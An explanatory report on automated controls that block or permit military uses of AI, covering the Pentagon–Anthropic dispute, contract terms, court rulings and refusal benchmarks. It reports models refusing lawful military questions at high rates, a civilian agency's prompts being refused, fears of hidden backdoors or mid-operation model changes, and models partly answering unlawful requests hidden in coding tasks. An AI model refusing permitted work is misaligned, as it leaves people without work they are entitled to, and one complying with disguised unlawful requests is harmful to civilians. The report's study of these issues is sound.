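# Human oversight and accountability when automated controls block or permit military uses of AI

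## What is an automated gate, and where do people stand in relation to it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, compare plans and draft paperwork, and the systems that do this work contain automated gates. An automated gate is any automatic control that determines whether a request to a military system goes ahead, stops or goes to a person. Examples include a login rule, a language model's trained habit of declining certain questions, and a program that compares a proposed target with a list of protected sites. Gates err both by stopping work that the law and the chain of command allow and by letting through work that somebody should have stopped. Human oversight here means the arrangements by which people approve, watch or reverse what the gates do. Accountability concerns who has to explain the outcome afterwards.

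### How commercial models reached US military networks

Passwords and lists of protected sites are older than language models. The newer element is a model that a private company trains and supplies with its own restrictions built in. In the United States, such models entered military use by separate routes for unclassified and classified work.

The Department of Defense (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War) launched GenAI.mil, an internal portal for unclassified work, in December 2025. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model were added on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three have a security rating, Impact Level 5, that covers sensitive but unclassified data. More than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used the portal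 by then, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, which lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the intended uses of ChatGPT on the portal.

Classified work began with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In late 2024 it partnered with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, to bring Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) traces this history. Claude became a component of Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts used Maven to find satellite imagery and drone footage, and the data then went to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Those details come from a BBC report that the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic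 AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, including Claude, as a spokesperson confirmed in October 2026 (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). It had designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on Claude's use. Anthropic lost its appeal in Washington in September, and its request for a rehearing was still pending on 18 November, when the government filed its opposition (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The exact timing of Claude's removal is less clear. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said in September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that Maven users now had ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).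 The BBC's sources said Claude was in use, including in operations against Iran, until the week before the October statement. Both accounts can be true if the later use was outside Maven.

The replacements come under agreements that the department announced in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI on its classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*).

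### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a planner on a classified network asks a language model to compare two options for striking a bridge near a clinic. The planner has authority to ask, the comparison is lawful staff work, and a commander will decide whether any strike takes place.

In version A, a filter blocks the request. The planner gets no comparison, although neither the law nor any order forbids one.

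In version B, the request passes and the model returns its comparison. The clinic's location in the data is out of date, and the planning software uses the same old location when it checks for protected sites. The commander approves one of the options, and civilians die.

Version A has a slight real-world parallel. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official complained that the Pentagon could not work with a model that might "unexpectedly block certain applications". The official was speaking during a contract dispute and described a worry without citing an incident.

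### One request, five kinds of gate

Access rules apply first. They determine who may open the system, from which network and with what clearance, regardless of what the user asks. The department sets these rules for its own networks, and its administrators can change them. A supplier may add its own limits. Anthropic, for example, restricted its government models to people who work in classified environments, according to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. A planner blocked at this gate usually learns at least that the account or the clearance was the obstacle.

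Once the planner is in, the model itself may decline the request. Here, a refusal means behaviour that the supplier trained into the model, rather than the action of a separate filter. Usually only the supplier can change this behaviour, through further training. Anthropic did this for its Claude Gov models, which it says "refuse less" when they handle classified information.

Anthropic and the government disputed in court whether a supplier can still change a model after the military has installed it. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into a deployed model and no "kill switch" for it, and that the Pentagon can test models before deployment, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed Claude Gov model. The court still ruled for the government, finding it sufficient that the company had trained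 the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges also cited occasions when the model had refused government tasks, problems that Anthropic later resolved. These accounts suggest that the supplier influences refusals through the original training and the next version, and that the Pentagon's best chance to catch an unwanted refusal is to test each version before installing it.

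Users do not always recognize a refusal. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put questions written by US Army veterans to 34 models and sorted the replies. A plain refusal cites safety or policy. A deflection gives only a generic answer, or changes the subject, without flatly declining. A model may also decline because it lacks the information, but that is not a gate. The planner with the bridge problem would notice a plain refusal at once, but could mistake a deflection for a mediocre answer.

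A runtime filter is software separate from the model, often a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories such as allowed and forbidden), that checks requests before they reach the model, answers after the model produces them, or both. In version A, this is the gate that blocks the planner. Whoever runs the filter can change it, and the contract determines who runs it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company updates the classifiers and runs its own "safety stack", its name for the filters, monitoring and other controls around its models. A supplier in that position can change what gets through from day to day without changing the model.

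Filters also tend to be the hardest gates for a planner to see into. FitzGerald and colleagues found that some models returned blank replies, and could only infer that a filter was the likely cause. They counted these replies separately because runtime guardrails are much easier to change or remove than trained behaviour. Wei and Shu use the term "audit asymmetry" for the general problem that when only the supplier can see how a system works, the operator may be unable to reconstruct why an output disappeared. Their paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, but the blank replies fit it well.

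If the model does answer, the comparison enters the planning process, where workflow checks apply. The best-known check is the no-strike list, a register of protected places and objects that the military builds and maintains. Under *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on estimating collateral damage, staff identify and nominate an entry, verify it, coordinate and approve it, distribute the list, and change an entry's status when the facts change. The list becomes an automated gate only when software compares a target's coordinates with it and blocks any match.

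Such software can readily show the planner which entry matched, but it may be harder to tell why the entry is there. Germany attached a reservation on this point to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016). The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, may list a site for reasons of policy as well as law, so an attack on a listed site is not always a violation of law. A match therefore shows that somebody with authority has protected the site, but not whether attacking it would be unlawful.

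The last gate is an interlock on the weapon, a mechanism that prevents release until set conditions hold, such as a completed arming sequence. Manufacturers build interlocks to the military's specification, and changing one requires engineering work that the military controls. A crew can normally see that the weapon is not ready, but not always which condition failed. The planner's exchange with the model never reaches this gate directly. Scientific American noted that Claude, for example, summarised information for the department but could not pull a trigger.

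Wei and Shu propose a design rule that no model output may directly trigger the use of force, and that a designated person or institution must authorise it. OpenAI relies instead on limiting where its models run. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an "edge" device, meaning hardware in the field such as the weapon itself, and that its cloud-only agreement rules this out. This argument holds only if no weapon takes its instructions from the cloud over a data link.

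### Four possible results

A gate either stops a request or lets it through, and either result can be right or wrong.

| | Gate lets it through | Gate stops it |
|---|---|---|
| **The request is lawful and authorised** | Right permit: the planner gets the comparison | False block: version A |
| **The request should stop** | False permit: version B, at the no-strike check | Right block: the check catches the clinic |

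In Version B, the runtime filter was right to pass the planner's question, which was lawful. The false permit came later, when the no-strike check cleared a strike that it should have stopped. The software worked correctly, but the location it compared with the target was wrong. A better filter on the model would not have protected the people in the clinic unless it had also blocked lawful questions about bridges.

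The table uses both "lawful" and "authorised" because a strike can be lawful but unauthorised. If commanders have listed a site as off limits purely for policy reasons, the gate is working correctly when it blocks a strike there, even if the law of war would allow the attack.

A gate can also break, either failing closed and blocking every request, which makes every blocked legitimate request a false block, or failing open and letting every request through, including forbidden ones. Wei and Shu grant that failing closed may be safer but call a system that always does so "strategically brittle" if the military has no replacement for the missing model. People also notice a false block sooner than a request wrongly let through. The planner in version A knows within seconds that something has gone wrong, whereas nobody in version B knows until after the strike.

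### Where people stand

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. The commander in the bridge case holds that position over the strike. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as an operator might supervise a defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles. A human out of the loop has no chance to intervene before the action is complete. (The US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets its standard in other words: "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.)

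Automated gates create another position that these phrases tend to obscure. Suppose the department appoints an officer to review whatever the filter stops. In version A, the request goes to that officer, who can override the block and let the request proceed. In version B, the filter stops nothing, so the officer receives nothing. A person who reviews only blocks is in the loop only for stopped requests. That reviewer can correct false blocks but, however careful the review, will never see a false permit.

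The phrase "in the loop" also covers different jobs. OpenAI uses it for cleared safety and alignment researchers who help to improve its systems over time, which is different from approving individual requests. A person can also have real authority to approve a choice after a gate has narrowed the options. Wei and Shu observe that a human may remain nominally in the loop while an outside supplier effectively determines the available options. The commander in version A keeps full authority over the strike but has to exercise it without the comparison.

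### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

People use these words interchangeably after something goes wrong, and they come apart in practice.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. The commander in version B must explain to an investigating officer why the strike went ahead, even if every step followed procedure.

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or credit, which depends on what the person knew and could have done. An analyst who read that the clinic had moved and never corrected the record would deserve blame even if no investigator ever found out.

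Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or be punished, and it can exist without moral fault. If the supplier in version A had guaranteed uninterrupted service in its contract, it might owe the department money for the blocked request even though its engineers had taken all reasonable care.

None of the three applies to the software. Heather Roff, the main author of the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, said in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* that nobody blames a rock for falling off a mountain, and that the people who design and use a tool remain responsible. In version B, the many candidates include the staff who maintained the clinic's entry, the engineers who connected the planning software to old data, the planner who passed the comparison on and the commander who approved the strike.

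## Who decides what a military AI system will refuse?

Suppliers control a model's trained refusals and, under some contracts, the runtime filter. In January 2026 the Pentagon set out to stop them from using either to block lawful military work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That language lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it.

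A clause of this kind changes what users are permitted to ask, but the model will still decline whatever it was trained to decline. Hegseth also told the department to choose models without "usage policy constraints" that could get in the way of lawful military work, and that instruction may address these refusals. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Jessica Tillipman (2026), a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, reads the instruction as covering filters and refusals as well as contract terms. The words "usage policy" could be read more narrowly, but the General Services Administration later proposed a clearer draft clause for civilian agencies that would forbid AI systems to refuse an output or an analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

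The Pentagon's clash with Anthropic began a few months before the memo to which Tillipman traces it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order describes how the two sides began discussing a deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil in fall 2025, and how the department told Anthropic that it must drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The memo later made that demand a rule for every supplier.

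### Three sets of terms

Anthropic's policy for military customers already permitted foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and during the talks the company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which applied even to lawful missions. Both were already in force when the department's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting.

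OpenAI reached its classified agreement within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic. OpenAI has the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. But the contract text it published first permits use of the system "for all lawful purposes" and then adds exceptions, most of which rely on existing law.

OpenAI's clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause adds no restriction where no rule requires human control. Since the department writes its own policy, it could in principle loosen the clause by revising that policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, and that those standards will continue to bind even if the government changes them. The published text only partly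 supports this. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date. In Tillipman's view, nobody outside can assess how the contract freezes these standards without seeing the full agreement.

OpenAI's first surveillance terms ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees then signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, users organised a boycott, and on 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording. The new terms say the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking with commercially purchased personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

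Tillipman's main worry about the new wording is the word "intentionally". An analyst might ask the model to map a foreign network and receive profiles of Americans who had been in touch with it, even though nobody set out to watch Americans. Whether the clause applies would then depend on how the department, in the first instance, characterises the task. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised much the same problem as an engineering matter, warning the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

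The arrangements differ most in how much control the company has over the filters. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack and will not supply models without safety training. Anthropic had far less control over Claude Gov. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. Once a Claude Gov model was running, Anthropic's two prohibitions depended on the contract and whatever behavior the model had retained from training. OpenAI drew this contrast itself, saying that other laboratories had cut back their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies.

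Under its reported deal, Google would adjust its filters at the government's request and would have no veto over operations. The government would therefore decide how strict Google's filters are.

Another phrase, "minimal refusal rates", reportedly comes from a draft. It is disputed and has drawn two denials, so it would be unsafe to treat it as a term of any deal. The requirement would be new, though. "Any lawful use" concerns what is permitted, whereas a limit on refusals would require a supplier to change how its model behaves, and the parties would first have to agree on how to measure a refusal. Unless the limit applied only to lawful and authorised requests, a supplier could also meet it by removing correct refusals along with mistaken ones.

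### If the safety stack blocks a lawful use

Tillipman asks which provision controls if OpenAI's safety stack blocks something that the any-lawful-use standard permits. Version A of the bridge case describes such a block, where a filter stops a planner's lawful comparison of two strike options.

In a dispute, the department would cite its permission to use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI would cite its discretion over the stack. The published clauses make the department's permission subject to "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could argue that its filters are such a protocol, and the department could argue that a mission is an operational requirement. OpenAI's claim of full discretion appears in its own summary of the agreement, but the contract language it quotes never mentions the stack. It is therefore hard for an outsider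 to say who would win in court.

If OpenAI's filter blocks a planner's request, no judge hears the dispute, and the request stays blocked until OpenAI changes the filter. Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement because it can stop a use as it is attempted, which a contract clause cannot. But if the filter passes something that OpenAI believes the contract forbids, the government acts on its own reading of "lawful", and the company has to object afterwards.

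OpenAI's filter would most likely block requests its customer wanted at first, then be weakened by commercial pressure over the following months, although no public case has yet tested this. Tillipman infers from the memo that the department does not want to rely on a model that refuses lawful requests because of a supplier's policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed aware of the pressure when he spoke to employees in March. He told them that they do not get to make operational decisions, and hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. Eight companies have since signed agreements for classified networks, so the department can credibly threaten to switch suppliers.

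### Which contract, and how soon a remedy

When a supplier objects to how the military uses its model, the supplier's rights depend on the legal form of the deal, which procurement lawyers call the contract vehicle.

The US government ordinarily buys through contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its main purchasing rulebook. It can end such a contract for its own convenience or order changes to the work. If the supplier disagrees, the Contract Disputes Act usually requires it to keep performing and bring a claim later, and the usual remedy is money. A company that believed its model was being used to help select targets in breach of contract could therefore have to keep supplying the model until its claim was resolved.

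Much of the reporting suggests that the military AI deals are Other Transaction agreements, which are more flexible than standard contracts and fall outside standard procurement rules. The Pentagon's July 2025 award to Anthropic was a two-year prototype agreement of this type, with a ceiling of $200 million. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to Other Transaction agreements, so a supplier has only the dispute process and exit rights it negotiated. OpenAI has not said which form its agreement takes.

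A model can also reach the military inside another company's product, as Claude did through Palantir. The companies whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. In such cases, the developer's rights may come from a commercial agreement with the platform company, and any contract it has with the government may not settle how soldiers use the model in the field.

Under any of these forms, the remedy tends to come months or years after the disputed use. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, but termination would end lawful uses too and would not undo what had already happened. The government might also not let a supplier withdraw its system. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready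 if Anthropic ordered them to stop using it. On 24 February, Hegseth had told Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

### Whose decision should it be?

The Pentagon's case is based on democratic authority. Voters choose the government that commands the armed forces, Congress and the courts set limits on what those forces may do, and a company's executives have no comparable mandate. On this view, a supplier that adds its own rule against a lawful use ordered by a commander is vetoing a government decision. Hegseth made this argument at the February meeting, calling Anthropic's concerns understandable but saying that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

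The practical version of the argument may be the better one. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) stressed the operational uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. (AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is an advocacy group, and Thayer filed a brief on the government's side.) A commander can plan much more easily around a limit that everyone understands in advance than around one that depends on how a company reads its own policy. Emil Michael of the Pentagon said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. The California judge, Rita Lin, treated this as an offer to relax the policy and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any further part in operational decisions. She may well have been right about the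 intention, but calling a company for an exception is not workable in a fast engagement.

The Pentagon's case is weakest where it relies on the word "lawful". Tillipman observes that when a decision is made, the government is the first and often the only interpreter of what the law allows. Amodei said that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance, so a use might be lawful only because legislators had never considered it.

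Anthropic did not claim a right to direct military operations. Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued instead from the limits of the product, much as a crane maker might refuse to certify a crane for a load it believes will break the cable, without claiming control of the building site. In an email of 15 January, he told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from what Anthropic knew of its models' capabilities, edge cases and failure modes. Based on its own training and testing, the company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

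This reasoning suits the weapons limit better than the surveillance limit. Anthropic would presumably have been troubled even by a perfectly reliable tool for watching Americans, and it said that giving up its restrictions would contradict its values. The customer can also test reliability. A limit based on failure rates ought to loosen as models improve, and somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough. The reasoning supports giving the supplier a say in that decision, but hardly the only say.

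The two positions are more compatible than the public quarrel suggested. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. Either the company or the government can decline a deal, but this becomes difficult once people depend on an installed model and a replacement is months away.

### Could a supplier stop a model mid-operation?

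Michael described that situation in a memo of 2 March 2026, the only analysis behind the designation that Lin reviewed. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned of hidden backdoors and of "drift", in which the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

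According to evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the supplier has a much more limited role. Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or to a prime contractor. The department and outside cloud providers then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. If the model passes, it goes into service and stays as it is. Anthropic cannot see the prompts and has no kill switch. It also cannot patch the model as a software company patches a program, because any change requires training a new model, which must go through the same testing before it replaces the old one.

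The government offered nothing to rebut this and stopped defending the mid-operation claim. It argued instead that a supplier could build unwanted behaviour into the next model before delivery, and that tests would struggle to detect it. Lin answered that this is true of any opaque AI model, whoever makes it, and that the department controls when a new model goes into service. She also noted that the department had produced no evidence that its own testing was inadequate. But no test can cover every request a soldier might make, so the department has to trust its supplier to some extent on requests it hasn't tested.

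In their fallback argument, the government's lawyers said that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of the department's contractual rights. If so, signing an any-lawful-use clause would not have removed the risk, and Lin inferred that Anthropic could not have escaped the sanctions simply by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

OpenAI's arrangement comes closer than Anthropic's to what Michael feared. Tillipman thinks the government accepted it because it removed the risk that a supplier would disable a model during an operation. She may be right about the contract, since the published clauses give OpenAI no right to halt anything. But OpenAI runs the safety stack in the cloud and updates the classifiers, so it has the technical means to tighten a filter during an operation, which Anthropic did not have with Claude Gov. Whether the department has since negotiated some control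 over such changes is not public.

Two incidents also added to the Pentagon's distrust. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial model, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The episode is good evidence that commercial refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, but rather weak evidence about Claude Gov. In the other incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court in Washington identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The record in California does not show whether the executive's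 doubts were moral, legal or technical. Before the department imposed the sanctions, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic challenged them on 9 March, one in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

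In the California case, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the sanctions while the case continued but left the department free to stop using Claude by ordinary means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The statute in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In Lin's view, a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is doing neither. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

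Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The evidence included a memo in which Michael linked the rising risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It also included his email to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal determination, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. It is hard to believe that he regarded the company as a likely saboteur when he sent it.

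The D.C. Circuit was less receptive from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that the judges weighed a contained financial harm to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during an active conflict. But they agreed to hear the case quickly. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department dissatisfied with a model could simply choose not to buy it.

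On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The statute in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader than the one Lin applied. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that the whole list implies bad intent. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority disagreed, reasoning that a company manipulates a model's design and operation when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the statute covers what the supplier does to the product, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

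The two courts also weighed the same technology differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on a model in service. Katsas wrote, in a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Both descriptions can be accurate, since Lin was describing a model after delivery and Katsas its training beforehand. But the majority's fear also assumes that testing would miss such a restriction or that the department would install the model regardless, and Lin found no evidence for that assumption.

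The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had legislated against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

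Her warning has some merit for suppliers other than Anthropic. If trained refusals count as manipulation, the majority's definition could cover any supplier that builds them in, and by the same logic it should also cover a filter that the supplier can adjust at will. To exclude a supplier, the Secretary must also find that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. This case casts doubt on how much those required findings protect suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says in its petition that the majority treated procedural shortfalls as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed the Secretary's mind.

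Both rulings can stand because they rest on different statutes. Lin's decision defeats the wider campaign against Anthropic, including the ban across civilian agencies and the order that contractors have no dealings with the company. The Washington decision lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. The Washington decision probably matters more to a supplier deciding what its model should refuse, because it allows the military to treat a refusal as a reason for exclusion.

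On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). It argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. Kevin Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. According to Foretek, the government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question.

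Two days later Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, though the other judges could take up the argument in Henderson's dissent. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, put the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled in the Washington case.

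## How often do automated gates get military requests wrong?

Tests of how often language models refuse military questions have found rates from 0% to 98%, depending mostly on the choice of questions. The tests cover trained refusals and, less directly, runtime filters. They do not cover no-strike checks or weapon interlocks, so they give no error rate for the gates nearest to a strike.

### Lawful questions that models refuse

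The highest rates come from FitzGerald and colleagues, who published their test in March 2026. They asked US Army veterans, one of them with 20 years in the Special Forces, for questions that soldiers would realistically and often ask but that a model might consider unsafe. The veterans wrote 221 questions without any help from AI, and the team put them to 31 public models. These are some of the results, in per cent:

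| Model | Answered | Deflected | Blank reply | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 60.3 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT 5 Nano | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 97.3 |

DeepSeek R1 and GPT 5 Nano were at opposite ends of the range of answer rates. Blank replies, which runtime filters probably caused, made up about a quarter of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failures to answer. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions with its reasoning mode off and 16.6% with it on.

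To score the replies, software searched each one for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a judge model decided whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection or an admission of ignorance. Three judge models agreed at least 98.6% of the time. But a vague reply that contained none of the listed phrases would have been counted as an answer, so the deflection rates are probably too low.

FitzGerald and his co-authors work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and they argue in their paper for models that never refuse. The company did publish a poor result for one of its own products, which refused 96.7% of the questions before the team modified it to answer most of them. A bigger problem is that outsiders cannot read the 221 questions. If a few of them asked for something a model should withhold, some of the refusals were correct.

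The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so even if every question was lawful, a soldier would not necessarily have 95% of a day's requests refused. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found almost no refusals with a different kind of question. Their team at Virginia Tech turned rules from US manuals on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions. One question is which constraint applies to an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage.

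Only six of the 21 models tested refused any questions. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, at nine (1.7%), and the lowest rate among the six was 0.4%. Altogether, the models refused 33 times in nearly 10,900 replies.

GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions but none of the doctrine questions, and it answered 94.3% of the doctrine questions correctly. DeepSeek R1 refused the veterans' questions least often of the public models, but it had the second-highest refusal rate on the doctrine questions, at 1.3%.

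Johns and colleagues checked their questions by hand to keep violence out, so that a refusal would not simply be a safety filter reacting to a keyword, while FitzGerald and colleagues wanted material that sets off such reactions. The format also matters, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question about proportionality correctly without writing anything its supplier would consider dangerous. Small changes in wording have large effects too. When FitzGerald's team had other models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, all 31 public models answered a larger share of the variations than of the originals. GPT-5 Mini's answer rate rose from 3.5% to 22.7%.

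Some military vocabulary got through the screening anyway. Johns and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused questions about when a unit may fire, apparently because of terms like "engage" and "hostile intent". There are few such cases, but they involve questions an officer would want help with.

The refusal rate a headquarters would see depends on its mix of work. If one request in 100 resembled the veterans' questions and the rest resembled the doctrine questions, GPT-5 Mini would refuse about 0.9% of all requests and DeepSeek R1 about 1.5%. If one in ten resembled the veterans' questions, the figures would be about 9.5% and 3.7%. A contract that set a maximum refusal rate would therefore have to specify the requests it applied to. The disputed Pentagon paperwork that The Intercept (2026) obtained sought "minimal refusal rates" but did not describe the requests.

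### Unlawful requests that models answer

To measure the opposite error, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 prompts that plainly sought violations of the law of war. They based the prompts on the 161 rules of customary humanitarian law compiled by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Customary rules bind states through practice rather than by treaty. One prompt asks how to disguise fighters as civilians. They tested eight models from late 2024 and early 2025.

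All eight models refused most of the 322 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every one, o3-mini 99.1%, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 98.8% each. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 95.0%, Qwen 2.5 72B 93.5%, and Llama 3.3 70B 93.2%. Mistral Large refused the fewest, 88.8%, and answered the other 36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the perfect score, answered only 65.5% of the benign prompts in the same study. When Mavi and colleagues gave it a standing instruction listing what humanitarian and human rights law forbid and require, it answered 94.4% of the benign prompts and still refused at least 98% of the unlawful ones, nearly always with an explanation. The result covers only one older model, but it is encouraging because much of the model's excess caution had apparently done nothing to stop unlawful requests.

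These refusal rates are not directly comparable with FitzGerald's. When asked whether prisoners may be flogged as a deterrent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said no and cited the law. Mavi and colleagues counted that as a refusal, though it correctly answers the question. They also acknowledge that their prompts are simple and explicit. When a prompt embedded the violation in a programming task, some models objected but then supplied part of the code.

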